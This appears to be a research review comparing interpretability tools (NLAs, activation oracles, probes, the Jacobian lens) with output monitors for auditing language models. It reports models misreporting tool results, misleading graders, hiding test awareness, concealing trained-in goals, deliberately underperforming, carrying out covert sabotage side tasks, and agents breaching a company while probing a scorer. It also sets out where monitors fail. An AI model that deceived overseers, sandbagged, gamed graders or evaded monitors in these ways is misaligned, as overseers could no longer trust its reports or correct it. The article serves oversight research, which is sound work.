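Anthropic used NLAs in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The model that switched languages was a good test because nobody knew why it switched. In one transcript, a distressed user wrote in English and mentioned vodka, and the model replied in Russian. The NLAs' descriptions referred to Russian well before the reply, and even before the word "vodka". Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" didn't change the language of the reply. Across five transcripts, each with a different language, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language the model would later use and almost never mentioned any other foreign language.

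The researchers guessed that someone had translated training prompts into English but left the answers in the original language, which would teach a model to look for signs of a user's "real" language. They later found training data of exactly this kind. The data is strong evidence because it is independent of anything the NLA wrote.

In another case, testers had the model solve an arithmetic problem with a rigged code tool, which returned 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict, despite instructions to report results accurately. The descriptions suggested it had worked out 491 before using the tool. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each sparse autoencoder feature contributes to one output. A feature for "ends in 91" was active while the model read the problem, and it outweighed the feature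 for "ends in 92" from the tool.

The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave the misreported answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. The graph supports their account of the arithmetic but is much weaker evidence that the model had no plan to deceive.

### Recognising a test without saying so

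Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or internal, that it is being tested. One of Anthropic's tests checks whether a model will blackmail an engineer after learning that he plans to shut it down and is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 declined and never mentioned in its written reasoning that it might be in a test. But an NLA description included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

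To measure how common this was, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from each response and had the NLA describe the activation at each one. A language model then graded the descriptions, and a transcript counted as showing test awareness if any of its 50 descriptions referred to a test. Descriptions that only noted the format of an exam question didn't count. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them. This shows that the grader classifies the descriptions well, but it doesn't show whether the NLA's descriptions are accurate.

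By this measure, awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never said it suspected a test. Stated awareness exceeded 5% only in the blackmail scenario. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports measured awareness rates of 16% on a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding, 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and under 1% in ordinary conversations on claude.ai.

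Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose 5% as the cut-off because 2 of 50 transcripts from Anthropic employees' real coding sessions also counted as aware. Both were conversations about designing evaluations. With only 50 transcripts, the true rate in such sessions could be as high as 14%, so a rate just above 5% is weak evidence that an evaluation differs from real use. The rates of 16% and 26% are stronger evidence because they exceed 14%.

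The counting method also affects the numbers. If one description in a thousand wrongly mentioned a test, and the errors were independent, about 5% of transcripts would be wrongly counted as aware. The method can also miss awareness. If only 1% of a long response's tokens show signs of it, a random sample of 50 tokens will miss all of them 61% of the time. Sampling probably missed some awareness in the blackmail scenario, where the NLA found awareness less often than the model stated it. But sampling can't explain why even tokens right next to such statements often showed no sign of awareness.

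Nobody can directly observe whether the model recognises a test, so the researchers checked the measure by rewriting the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic, which should lower measured awareness. For example, an exam question about identifying a compound became a message from someone who had just made it in the lab. Measured awareness stayed the same or fell on all 11, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise. The researchers conclude that the measure is good for comparing conditions, but that a rate of 26% shouldn't be read as the model's own estimate of the chance that it is being tested.

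If an overseer asks the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test, the model might notice clues that it missed while responding, or it might not answer honestly. An NLA takes only one activation at a time as input, so it has less opportunity to infer something new. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present this advantage as speculation and add that probes might measure awareness as well.

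### Looking for a hidden motive

The researchers had no known answer against which to check their audit of Opus 4.6. For a test that did have one, they used a model organism, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that another Anthropic team had trained to exploit flaws in reward models (the models that score answers during training). Part of its training text described an invented Oxford study listing 52 of these flaws, including a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught it to act on 47 of them and to hide this.

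Claude Sonnet 4.6, run as an agent, investigated this model with different sets of tools. It succeeded only if its report established that the model had learned that its odd habits were documented flaws in reward models; finding the habits wasn't enough. Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA succeeded 12–15% of the time, and agents without one less than 3%, even with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder had features for single habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none that connected them.

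The NLA's own training included none of the text about the Oxford study, which is the most impressive part of the result. However, both of its halves started as copies of the misaligned model, so they already contained knowledge of the study. The researchers also knew from earlier work which layer to read, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't. The choice matters because NLAs at a later layer produced text that mentioned particular flaws but not the general idea of reward models.

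Whether the NLA helped depended on which training data the agents could search. When they could search only the early training text, which contained the invented study, many found the study almost immediately, and the NLA didn't help. Agents with access to all the training data did worse because they mostly searched the later stages, and the NLA improved their results. The NLA didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits agents found in any condition.

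At a success rate of 12–15%, a single investigation will usually fail. Ten independent investigations would have a 72–80% chance of at least one success, but someone would still have to work out which of the ten reports was correct.

The method needs a lot of compute, which limits how widely it can be used. Reinforcement learning for one NLA, on a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Once trained, an NLA generates hundreds of tokens for each activation, so describing every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. An overseer then has to choose which parts to read, which requires some idea of where the fault might be.

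### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them. In an example from Anthropic, a model plays a game where it gives hints about a secret word but must never say it. The overseer passes the model's activations to the oracle and asks what the word is.

*Activation Oracles* (2025) trained oracles for four models, including a 70-billion-parameter Llama and Claude Haiku 3.5. Each oracle is a lightly retrained copy of the model it reads. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes the standard training data, which combines questions about conversations, yes-or-no classification tasks, and exercises in which the oracle predicts the text before or after an activation. Training an oracle takes much less compute than training an NLA. The Llama oracle took 90 processor-hours,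 while the NLA for the smaller Gemma model took nearly 600 for reinforcement learning alone.

The training questions need known answers, so they mostly concern things that researchers can establish from the text. A question can also suggest its own answer. If an overseer asks whether the model represents the user as Russian, the oracle might guess yes because the question makes that answer seem plausible. An unprompted mention of Russian by an NLA is better evidence. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simply rewording a question shifted scores by up to 10 percentage points in either direction.

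*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) handles one part of this problem, the oracle's possible preference for the last option mentioned in a question. The researchers ask the oracle whether the model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment", then ask again with the two options reversed. They compare how strongly the oracle favours each answer and average over the two orders, so that any such preference cancels out.

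Oracles can also give a correct answer for the wrong reason. An oracle may reconstruct the nearby text from an activation and then answer from that text, as any reader of the transcript could. *Building Better Activation Oracles* calls this text inversion and notes that it makes oracles hard to evaluate. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites tests in which about half of the oracles' free-text answers were too generic to check, and notes that an oracle's answer doesn't indicate how certain the oracle is.

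An oracle built from the model under suspicion may miss that model's faults. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) summarises an experiment by Fornasiere and colleagues, who gave one model a fixation on Italian food and another a fixation on military submarines, then built an oracle from each. Each oracle detected the other model's fixation but often missed that of the model it was built from. The same pattern appeared with 20 models that had secret words. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) therefore distinguishes between whether a concept is present in an activation and whether the oracle can put it into words.

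This contrasts with the hidden-motive benchmark, where an NLA built from the misaligned model did reveal the motive. The difference may come from how the faults were trained in, or from the NLA's extra training to reconstruct activations. Until the cause is known, it seems safer to build an oracle from an earlier version of the model that probably lacks the fault, and to treat the oracle's failure to mention a topic as weak evidence.

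### Words the model is ready to say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) uses a method called the Jacobian lens to list the words that an activation makes the model more likely to say, immediately or later. The method does not require training a second model to write descriptions.

Suppose a researcher changes an activation h slightly at one layer and token t. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final activation at that token and at every later token t′. The lens averages this effect over 1,000 prompts:

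J = average of ∂h_final(t′)/∂h(t), over all t′ ≥ t

An activation can make a word more likely for reasons specific to one text, so averaging across texts keeps only the general tendency. To read a new activation, the researcher multiplies it by J and applies the model's usual final step, which scores every token in the vocabulary. The researcher then takes the highest-scoring tokens as the reading.

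When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to count to five while introspecting, the words the lens found included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. In a model that researchers had trained to score well with biased reward models, the lens found "reward" and "bias". In another model, which tended to write malicious code, it found "secretly" and "trick".

The lens is a fixed calculation, so it can't produce a made-up explanation as a verbaliser can. But it gives only single words, so it misses ideas that take several tokens to express (the paper discusses extensions for these). Its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. The overseer also has to interpret the words. "Trick" is easy to interpret in a model trained to write malicious code, but in an unfamiliar model it could just as well refer to a trick the user described.

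According to the paper, these representations do more than prepare the model's output. When they were suppressed, the model could still write fluently but did poorly on more complex reasoning. They are therefore a sensible place to look for a hidden plan, though most of the model's features lie outside this set.

### Confirming a reading by intervention

Even an accurate description shows only what an activation represents. To find out whether the model relies on it, an overseer can edit the description and see if the output changes to match. Let z be the original description, z′ the edited one, and R the reconstructor. The difference

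Δ = R(z′) − R(z)

is a direction in activation space, which the overseer adds to the real activation while the model runs:

h′ = h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

The number α sets the strength of the steering. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". At the end of that line, the NLA's description already mentioned a rabbit. They edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and added the resulting direction at that token. With enough steering, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house".

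The experiment worked only about half the time, and some of the endings were incoherent. Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, so the plan may also exist at other tokens or layers. A simpler possible explanation for the success is that the direction makes the model say "mouse" in any context, since the edited text contained that word.

A second experiment avoids this problem. It was prompted by a case in which Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, used a macro after being told not to, then added a variable to its code stating that it hadn't. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the variable was meant to mislead whoever graded the task. To study similar behaviour in a controlled setting, the researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number but included a formula in its instructions that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave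 an even number and never mentioned the reward.

The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of a single token at the end of the formula. The edit didn't mention any number, but steering with it made odd answers much more common. Steering with a random direction had a smaller effect, so the increase wasn't just a result of disturbing the model. This is good evidence that, in this example, the model relied on the information about the reward. The example is fragile, though, because small changes to the prompt altered the model's answers, and the behaviour didn't seem to reproduce through Anthropic's public interface.

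### Suppressing the recognition of a test

If a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, it should behave worse when an overseer suppresses that recognition. During the Opus 4.6 audit, Anthropic's researchers made steering directions for this purpose by recording activations on a prompt that said the model was being tested, then subtracting the activations on a matched prompt that didn't say this. They could then add the difference at every layer to strengthen the recognition, or subtract the difference to weaken it.

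Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried both positive and negative steering on six evaluations. On all six, the NLA's measure of awareness rose with positive steering and fell with negative steering. In the audit's own data, six of the nine alignment evaluations showed almost no awareness even without steering. On the other three, both measured and stated awareness fell steadily as the negative steering got stronger.

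The increases are less informative than they look, because the researchers added the direction at every layer, including the one the NLA reads. The NLA may have just described what they added. The decreases are better evidence, especially since the model's own statements changed too. But these results are about awareness and don't show whether the model behaved worse without it.

There is some evidence that models behave better when they recognise a test. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appear in the lens's readings during alignment tests, and that ablating these representations can bring out malicious behaviour the model had not otherwise shown. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes a related study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception.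 Covert rule-breaking became more common when the researchers removed signs of test awareness from models' written reasoning, and less common when they added such signs. According to The Decoder, Anthropic had seen similar behaviour in Opus 4.6 and earlier models.

An ablation might increase bad behaviour by damaging the model's safety training, even if the model wasn't hiding anything. An overseer should therefore make edits of the same size along random directions and along directions for unrelated concepts, and check that these don't increase bad behaviour as much. Even a well-controlled edit could have side effects. For example, a representation of "fake" might also help the model recognise a forged email, so removing it could make the model easier to fool.

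Rewriting a test to be more realistic leaves the model unchanged, so it avoids these problems, but the model may still detect clues the testers missed. If bad behaviour increases both when the testers make the scenario more realistic and when they suppress the model's internal recognition of the test, damage from the edit is a much less likely explanation.

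## How internal checks and output monitors compare on the same models

An overseer choosing between an internal check and an output monitor has to consider what each needs and how it tends to fail. The table compares output monitors with three kinds of internal check.

| | Output monitor | Probe | NLA or activation oracle | Feature tracing (SHIFT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Text, ideally with the chain of thought | Activations | Activations, plus a second model that can read them | Activations, gradients and a sparse autoencoder |
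| Cost per case | One call to a language model | Almost nothing beyond running the model | Up to hundreds of generated tokens per activation | Minutes of computing per classifier, plus a person to judge dozens of features |
| Needed beforehand | A description of the fault | Labelled examples of the fault | Some idea of where to look | Labels for the task, but no idea of the fault |
| Resulting evidence | A verdict on text that a reviewer can reread | A score | A description in words | A list of features and the effect of removing each |
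| Typical failure | The text doesn't reveal the fault | The probe detects something that merely accompanied the fault in its training data | The description contains invented details | The autoencoder has no feature for the signal |

The table doesn't show whether internal checks or output monitors catch more faults. Researchers have to run both on the same models to find out, and the results of the studies that have done so seem to conflict.

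### Auditing models for hidden behaviours

In 2025, Anthropic ran an auditing game with a model whose hidden objective was to exploit flaws in its reward. Four teams of people who didn't know the objective tried to find it, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three succeeded. Games like this need skilled people, who can't play again once they know the answer. With only four teams, it is also hard to tell whether success came from a good tool or a good team.

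AuditBench uses an AI agent instead of people, and 56 models instead of one. Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some, such as flattering the user, show up in many answers, while others, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, appear only in certain situations.

The researchers taught each behaviour either with thousands of conversations that demonstrate it or with 40,000 documents describing fictional evaluations in which PRISM-4 showed it. They then trained the models not to confess, either with examples of good concealment alone or with a stronger method, called KTO, that also used confessions as examples of what to avoid. Combining the two teaching methods with the two concealment methods gave four models for each of the 14 behaviours, or 56 in total.

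The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was investigating, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if any of them matched. It investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
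|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling | 34.5–35.0% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Text completion gives the model raw text to continue, without the usual chat format. User sampling makes the model write the user's next message, and prefilling makes it start its answer with chosen words. In the scaffolded versions, another model writes many varied prompts for the technique, runs them and returns the results to the agent. These techniques don't need access to the model's activations, but they require more control over the prompt than an ordinary chat window gives.

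The five white-box tools were two kinds of steering, a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle and the logit lens, which converts a middle-layer activation directly into predicted words. How much they helped depended on how the researchers had trained the model. Under the milder concealment training, the tools raised the agent's average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents, but made almost no difference on models trained on conversations (34.4% against 33.5%). Under the stronger concealment training, the agent did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse with the tools than without them.

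One behaviour, scepticism of AI regulation when a user brings up specific laws, accounts for a sizeable part of the gain from 40.2% to 46.9%. The agent identified it in 1 of 16 runs by chat alone, 8 of 16 with the autoencoder and 14 of 16 with the oracle. Averaged over 14 behaviours and five tools, those two improvements contribute about 1.8 of the 6.7 points. With scaffolded prefilling and with scaffolded text completion, the agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs.

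These results favour black-box tools, but the comparison isn't quite even. The autoencoder, oracle and logit lens read activations from 50 generic prompts, while the scaffolded tools wrote new prompts and could use a hint from the agent about what to try. Some of their advantage may come from better prompts, which an internal tool could use too. Prompting also had diminishing returns. On the models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger concealment training, no tool of either kind improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

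### Good evidence that the agent didn't use

Some tools gave informative results in separate tests but didn't help the agent much. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and offer three explanations for it.

Agents often didn't use the tool, or used it badly. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never called it. Agents with prefilling often made the model begin with words it would probably have chosen anyway. Scaffolding helps here because it doesn't depend on the agent having good ideas for prompts.

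Tools also distracted agents. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, which the agents then investigated. Agents that read summaries from Petri, a separate auditing program that tests models in long conversations, questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them, and their overall success fell to 30.9%.

Finally, agents failed to turn clues into the right hypothesis. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. The autoencoder found a good clue in features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. Agents also failed in this way with black-box evidence. Petri's summaries plainly described a model that became increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, but agents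 mistook this for sycophancy.

AuditBench measures how useful a tool is to a particular agent, and a more capable agent might learn more from the same activations. Claude Haiku 4.5 is well behind the best models of late 2026. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that scaffolding may matter less as agents improve, but they didn't test this.

### Lie detectors on models with hidden goals

An auditor who suspects a model has a particular goal can ask about it and, if the model denies it, use a lie detector on the denial. Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors this way on 13 models they had trained to have a hidden behaviour and deny it. For example, one model invents academic citations when asked about AI safety, and another deliberately does badly at maths questions in English. Each model refers to its behaviour openly in its chain of thought but denies it in its answer.

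Two of the detectors were the 2025 deception probe and Cooney and colleagues' follow-up probe. Another classified the model by the probabilities of its answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions, put to it after the denial. The table gives medians, and a score of 0.5 on either measure is no better than guessing.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained models | AUROC, trained models |
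|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Follow-up probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

The 2025 probe is close to guessing on the trained models by balanced accuracy, but its AUROC equals the follow-up probe's. The difference in balanced accuracy probably comes from the thresholds. If the scores for lies and honest answers follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.75 can reach a balanced accuracy of 0.68 with the best threshold. With a threshold that flags 1% of honest answers, it catches about 9% of lies and its balanced accuracy is 0.54. The 2025 probe's scores therefore contain some information about which denials are lies, even though its threshold barely separates them from honest ones.

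The fourth detector was an output monitor. GPT-5.5 Pro read each conversation, including the chain of thought but not the system prompt, and rated its confidence that the model had lied. Its balanced accuracy was 0.82, much better than the others. However, Cooney and colleagues had discarded every response whose reasoning didn't clearly show the hidden belief, so the monitor only had to find lies that the model's reasoning already exposed. They acknowledge that this partly explains its lead. The test can't show how well such a monitor would do on a model whose reasoning doesn't reveal its goal.

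### Contextual and introspective falsehoods

In October 2026, researchers at FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, reported much better results for probes on some of the same models. Their paper, *Telling FIBS*, uses a distinction that explains when an output monitor could work. A *contextual falsehood* contradicts something earlier in the conversation, so anyone who reads the whole transcript can catch it. For example, an agent runs a program's tests, sees that three fail, and tells the user that they all passed.

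The transcript of an *introspective falsehood* doesn't show whether the model believes what it says. An evaluator has to establish what the model believes in another way, either by asking the same question without the pressure that might make it lie or by knowing which belief its training gave it.

Contextual falsehoods are much easier to collect, because a label based on the transcript holds for any competent model. The FAR.AI researchers assembled 163,016 transcripts, half of them containing a falsehood. Most come from existing datasets, with an added question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a "Yes" or "No" reply. The reply can be true or false whether the earlier answer was honest or dishonest, so a probe can't succeed just by recognising suspicious conversations. They then tested whether probes trained on this data also detected introspective falsehoods.

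To score a denial, they add the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and run the model twice, once with the reply "Yes." and once with "No.". If f is the probe's output, the score is

s = f(transcript + "Yes.") − f(transcript + "No.")

Anything that raises the output for both replies, such as an alarming topic, cancels out.

One experiment shows that activations can help distinguish lies from honest answers with identical text. The researchers trained a model to recommend renting processors from Bird Labs, a fictional cloud company, and to deny having this goal. If an auditor asks this model and one without the goal whether they secretly promote Bird Labs, and both say no, only the first is lying. A monitor that reads only the text must give both denials the same score, so its AUROC would be 0.5. The probe separated such denials with an AUROC of 0.995. With a threshold chosen in advance,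 it caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials.

The transcripts match only because the researchers removed the chain of thought. They had kept only lies that a monitor could recognise from the reasoning, so an output monitor that could read it would have caught them too. The experiment is good evidence about what a probe can do when the reasoning is missing, but weaker evidence about models that never write such reasoning down.

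### Eight models, and where the probe failed

The researchers ran a larger test on eight models, seven of which came from Cooney and colleagues. They asked each model about its own hidden goal and about goals it didn't have, then compared the false denials with the honest ones. An activation oracle judged the same denials. The self-report score in the table comes from the probabilities the model gives to the two replies after "Did you respond truthfully?":

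self-report = log p("No") − log p("Yes")

Even when a model always answers "Yes", the probability it gives that answer can help distinguish lies from honest denials. For example, if the probability of "Yes" is 99.9% after an honest denial and 95% after a lie, the scores are −6.9 and −2.9, so the lie gets the higher score.

| Model's hidden behaviour | Probe, AUROC | Self-report, AUROC | Oracle, AUROC | Lies the probe catches at a 2% false-positive rate |
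|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes Bird Labs | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 94% |
| Protects animals by dodging requests | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 50% |
| Praises Anthropic researchers' work | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 42% |
| Invents citations | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 37% |
| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 17% |
| Believes the user is a man | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 25% |
| Believes the user is a woman | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 48% |
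| Underperforms at maths | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 5% |

The probe and the self-report both have a median AUROC of 0.91. So on these models, an overseer with access to the probabilities of the model's replies could do about as well without reading any activations. This seriously limits the case for the probe, even though the text alone was useless. The self-report also did clearly better than the probe on the two models with beliefs about the user's gender, so the probe evidently missed much of the available information about those lies.

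This test is also less tightly controlled than the one with matching denials. Each model lied about its own goal and was honest about other goals, so a detector might partly respond to subjects from the model's training.

The FAR.AI researchers argue that the maths model may not believe it has the goal at the moment it denies it. When they put an example of the model underperforming earlier in the conversation, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. The oracle also did worst on this model. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers counted a denial as a lie only if the model had referred to its goal in its reasoning just before. If every missed lie can be explained as a lost belief, it is hard to see what result would count against the probe. An auditor also needs a detector that works on the denial alone, because nobody can supply an example of a behaviour they haven't discovered.

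The Bird Labs model has its hidden goal only when its system prompt says that the user is a business customer. The researchers trained it to act like the original model for users of the free version, and there it recommended Bird Labs in none of 159 test questions. When a free user asks about the goal, the model denies having one, and the probe flagged only 2% of those denials, the same as its false-positive rate. The researchers suggest that the free version's persona doesn't believe it has the goal. If so, the denial isn't a lie and the probe is right. But a probe's result applies only to the conversation it was run on, so an auditor who tested only the free version would clear a model that promotes Bird Labs to business customers.

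The probes also worked on falsehoods that nobody had planted. Models developed in China often repeat the government's position on politically sensitive questions, but sometimes answer truthfully. All four kinds of probe distinguished these two kinds of response with AUROCs of at least 0.98, except on the smallest model. A Claude model with access to the correct answers labelled the responses. On these questions, an output monitor fails only if it is censored in the same way.

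### Catching sabotage one step at a time

Sabotage by an agent leaves traces in the text, so output monitors should have a better chance of catching it. *Telling FIBS* compares internal checks with output monitors on SHADE-Arena and BashArena, collections of tasks in which an agent uses software tools. In some runs, the agent's system prompt told it to complete a harmful side task as well as the user's request. In one scenario, the user asked the agent to pay back friends after a holiday, and the agent also scheduled a transfer to an account the user hadn't mentioned.

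After every step, the researchers added a question to the agent's context, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", and calculated the probe's score from the two possible replies. The output monitors were language models that read the agent's messages and tool calls and rated each step from 0 to 100. A detector had to flag the first side-task step and every step after it.

The best probe had only a slightly higher AUROC than the strongest output monitor on both SHADE-Arena (0.987 against 0.977) and BashArena (0.980 against 0.976). The differences were much larger when each detector could flag only 1% of harmless steps. The table gives the share of side-task steps caught on BashArena under that limit, with AUROC in brackets.

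| Agent | Claude Haiku 5.5 as monitor | Agent monitoring itself | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 35% (0.976) | 42% (0.957) | 73% (0.980) |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 51% (0.967) | 0% (0.866) | 66% (0.972) |
| Kimi K3 | 48% (0.967) | 76% (0.978) | 92% (0.991) |

AUROC hides such differences because it averages over all thresholds. If a monitor gives its highest possible rating to more than 1% of harmless steps, the only way to bring its false-positive rate down to 1% is to set the threshold so high that it flags nothing. This happened when Nemotron-3 Ultra monitored itself, because it gave 1.03% of harmless steps the maximum rating of 100.

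When Claude Opus 5.5 monitored the Qwen agent on SHADE-Arena, Anthropic's safety filter blocked about half of the side-task steps and 5% of the harmless ones. The researchers counted each blocked step as the highest level of suspicion, so Opus 5.5 could not be used at a 1% limit either. A developer might avoid much of this problem by running its own monitor without such a filter or by asking for finer ratings.

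The probe's advantage also depends on the share of harmless steps that detectors are allowed to flag. On SHADE-Arena, GPT-6.1 Sol slightly beat the best probe at monitoring Kimi K3 even with a 1% limit, catching 65.1% of side-task steps compared with 64.5%. With a 5% limit, Sol caught 92.0% and the probe 89.2%. In monitoring Nemotron-3 Ultra with the 5% limit, Haiku 5.5 caught 88.9% and the best probe 78.9%. The paper's conclusion that probes outperformed every text monitor is therefore too broad.

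Even a 1% false-alarm rate per step is high for an agent that takes many steps. Harmless runs of the Qwen agent on BashArena averaged about 78 steps, so if false alarms were independent, over half of those runs would trigger at least one. False alarms probably cluster in fewer runs, but the researchers note that they could be a problem in real deployments. The researchers also set each threshold using the harmless steps from the test itself, which an overseer of a new task couldn't do.

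The probes had an advantage because the monitors saw neither the agent's reasoning nor the system prompt that described the side task, while an agent's activations can reflect both. A probe that detected only the instruction to do the side task would have raised false alarms on the steps before that task began, so the probes must have detected something more. But an agent that decides on its own to do something harmful has no such instruction in its context, and its activations may be harder to interpret.

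### How far written reasoning can be trusted

The FAR.AI researchers withheld the agents' reasoning because they expect future models' reasoning to be harder to monitor. The results therefore don't show that probes beat the best monitoring available today. OpenAI, for example, reviews both the actions and the chain of thought of its internal coding agents, according to a March 2026 description that *Telling FIBS* cites.

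Current open models often reveal a lot in their reasoning. In another FAR.AI test, a hint in the prompt led models to change their answers to multiple-choice questions, and the researchers kept cases in which the final answer didn't mention the hint. The reasoning of Nemotron-3 and Kimi K3 models mentioned the hint in 98–100% of the dishonest cases but also in 60–74% of the honest ones, so a monitor that flagged every mention would raise many false alarms. Cooney and colleagues found that their monitor, which read the reasoning, was more accurate on more capable models, at least when a prompt had told the models to lie. They hadn't told any of the models to hide their lies from a monitor.

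There are also signs that this won't last. *Telling FIBS* refers to many cases where developers accidentally put training pressure on the chain of thought, and in May 2026 OpenAI published an investigation of what such accidents do. If training rewards a model for how its reasoning reads, the reasoning may come to look better while the behaviour stays the same. Models can also do more and more without writing anything down. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), citing OpenAI, notes that as models become more capable, their reasoning seems to become less useful for monitoring.

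A model's reasoning also helps only if somebody reads it in time. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their cyber abilities. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour and reasoning afterwards, and reported in August that the attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the test's scorer worked. *Telling FIBS* says it is unclear why output monitors weren't already in use on agents of this generation, and suggests cost as a likely reason. If so, a cheap probe could help by selecting which steps a monitor reads, even where the monitor is more accurate than the probe.

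A monitor can have all the relevant text and still misjudge it. Li and colleagues gave three OpenAI models a piece of code, another model's analysis of its security, and the correct answer. These judges voted on whether the analysis was correct, partially correct or incorrect. On analyses by a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, their verdict matched a human expert's in 42% of cases, while always answering "correct" would have matched in 53%. Across three models' analyses, the judges labelled only 4 of the 34 incorrect ones as incorrect. In one case the DeepSeek model claimed that null characters (which mark the end of a string) could make a program write past the end of its memory. All three judges accepted this, although every function involved stops at the same null character. Judging technical work is probably harder than noticing an open admission of a lie, but overseers will need monitors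 to do both.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from whether the text already reveals the fault. Two activation oracles for the same base model, Qwen3.6-27B, illustrate this. In *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight*, one oracle had an average AUROC of 0.796 on tests such as detecting flattery and false claims to have run code, while a monitor that read only the transcript scored 0.828. The other oracle had a median of 0.94 on FAR.AI's hidden-goal denials, where the text gives a monitor little or no evidence. AuditBench is closer to the first set of tests, because many of its behaviours appear in ordinary answers if the agent asks the right question. The agent identified the animal welfare behaviour by chat alone in 60 of 64 runs.

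The same paper tests an option between the two. The researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B to answer questions about its own behaviour in a separate "observer" role, which can use everything the model computed during the conversation. The observer's average AUROC was 0.907. Two larger models with the same training, but no access to Qwen's computation, scored 0.684 and 0.647. This suggests that internal access helped. However, both larger models also did worse than the ordinary transcript monitor, so the training may not have suited them. The observer's lead also disappeared when both methods could reason before answering.

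A probe's accuracy can also depend on whether researchers created the fault by fine-tuning or by prompting. To find out why accuracy had dropped on their fine-tuned models, Cooney and colleagues gave ordinary models the system prompts that describe the secret belief about the user's gender. The follow-up probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on these prompted models, so fine-tuning probably caused its drop. The 2025 probe was close to chance even on the prompted models, so it seems unable to detect this kind of lie at all.

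AuditBench's base model, Llama 3.3 70B, could also put internal checks at a disadvantage. Cooney and colleagues consider it poor at introspection, and they found little evidence that most existing model organisms hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about. If a model has only learned to behave in a certain way, its activations may contain no belief for a tool to find. Sheshadri and colleagues take the opposite view of their own models, because those models readily confessed before concealment training.

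Much of the conflict between *Telling FIBS* and Cooney and colleagues comes from the choice of measure. On the seven models both studies tested, FAR.AI's probe caught a median of 37% of lies at a 2% false-positive rate, which corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 0.68, compared with 0.65 for the follow-up probe. A looser threshold would raise FAR.AI's figure, and the two sets of questions differ, but the results are much closer than the words "effective" and "ineffective" suggest.

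The probes do still differ in how well they rank lies above honest answers. In the closest comparison in *Telling FIBS*, the median AUROC is 0.94 for FAR.AI's probe and 0.75 for the follow-up probe. FAR.AI's probe is a small neural network that reads six layers and every token of the last exchange, while the follow-up probe reads one layer at one token. When the FAR.AI researchers trained single-layer linear probes on their own data, the median fell to between 0.74 and 0.86, depending on the layer. They estimate that the probe's architecture accounts for 0.09 of the 0.19 gap when the linear probe uses the best layer, and for all of it when it uses the worst.

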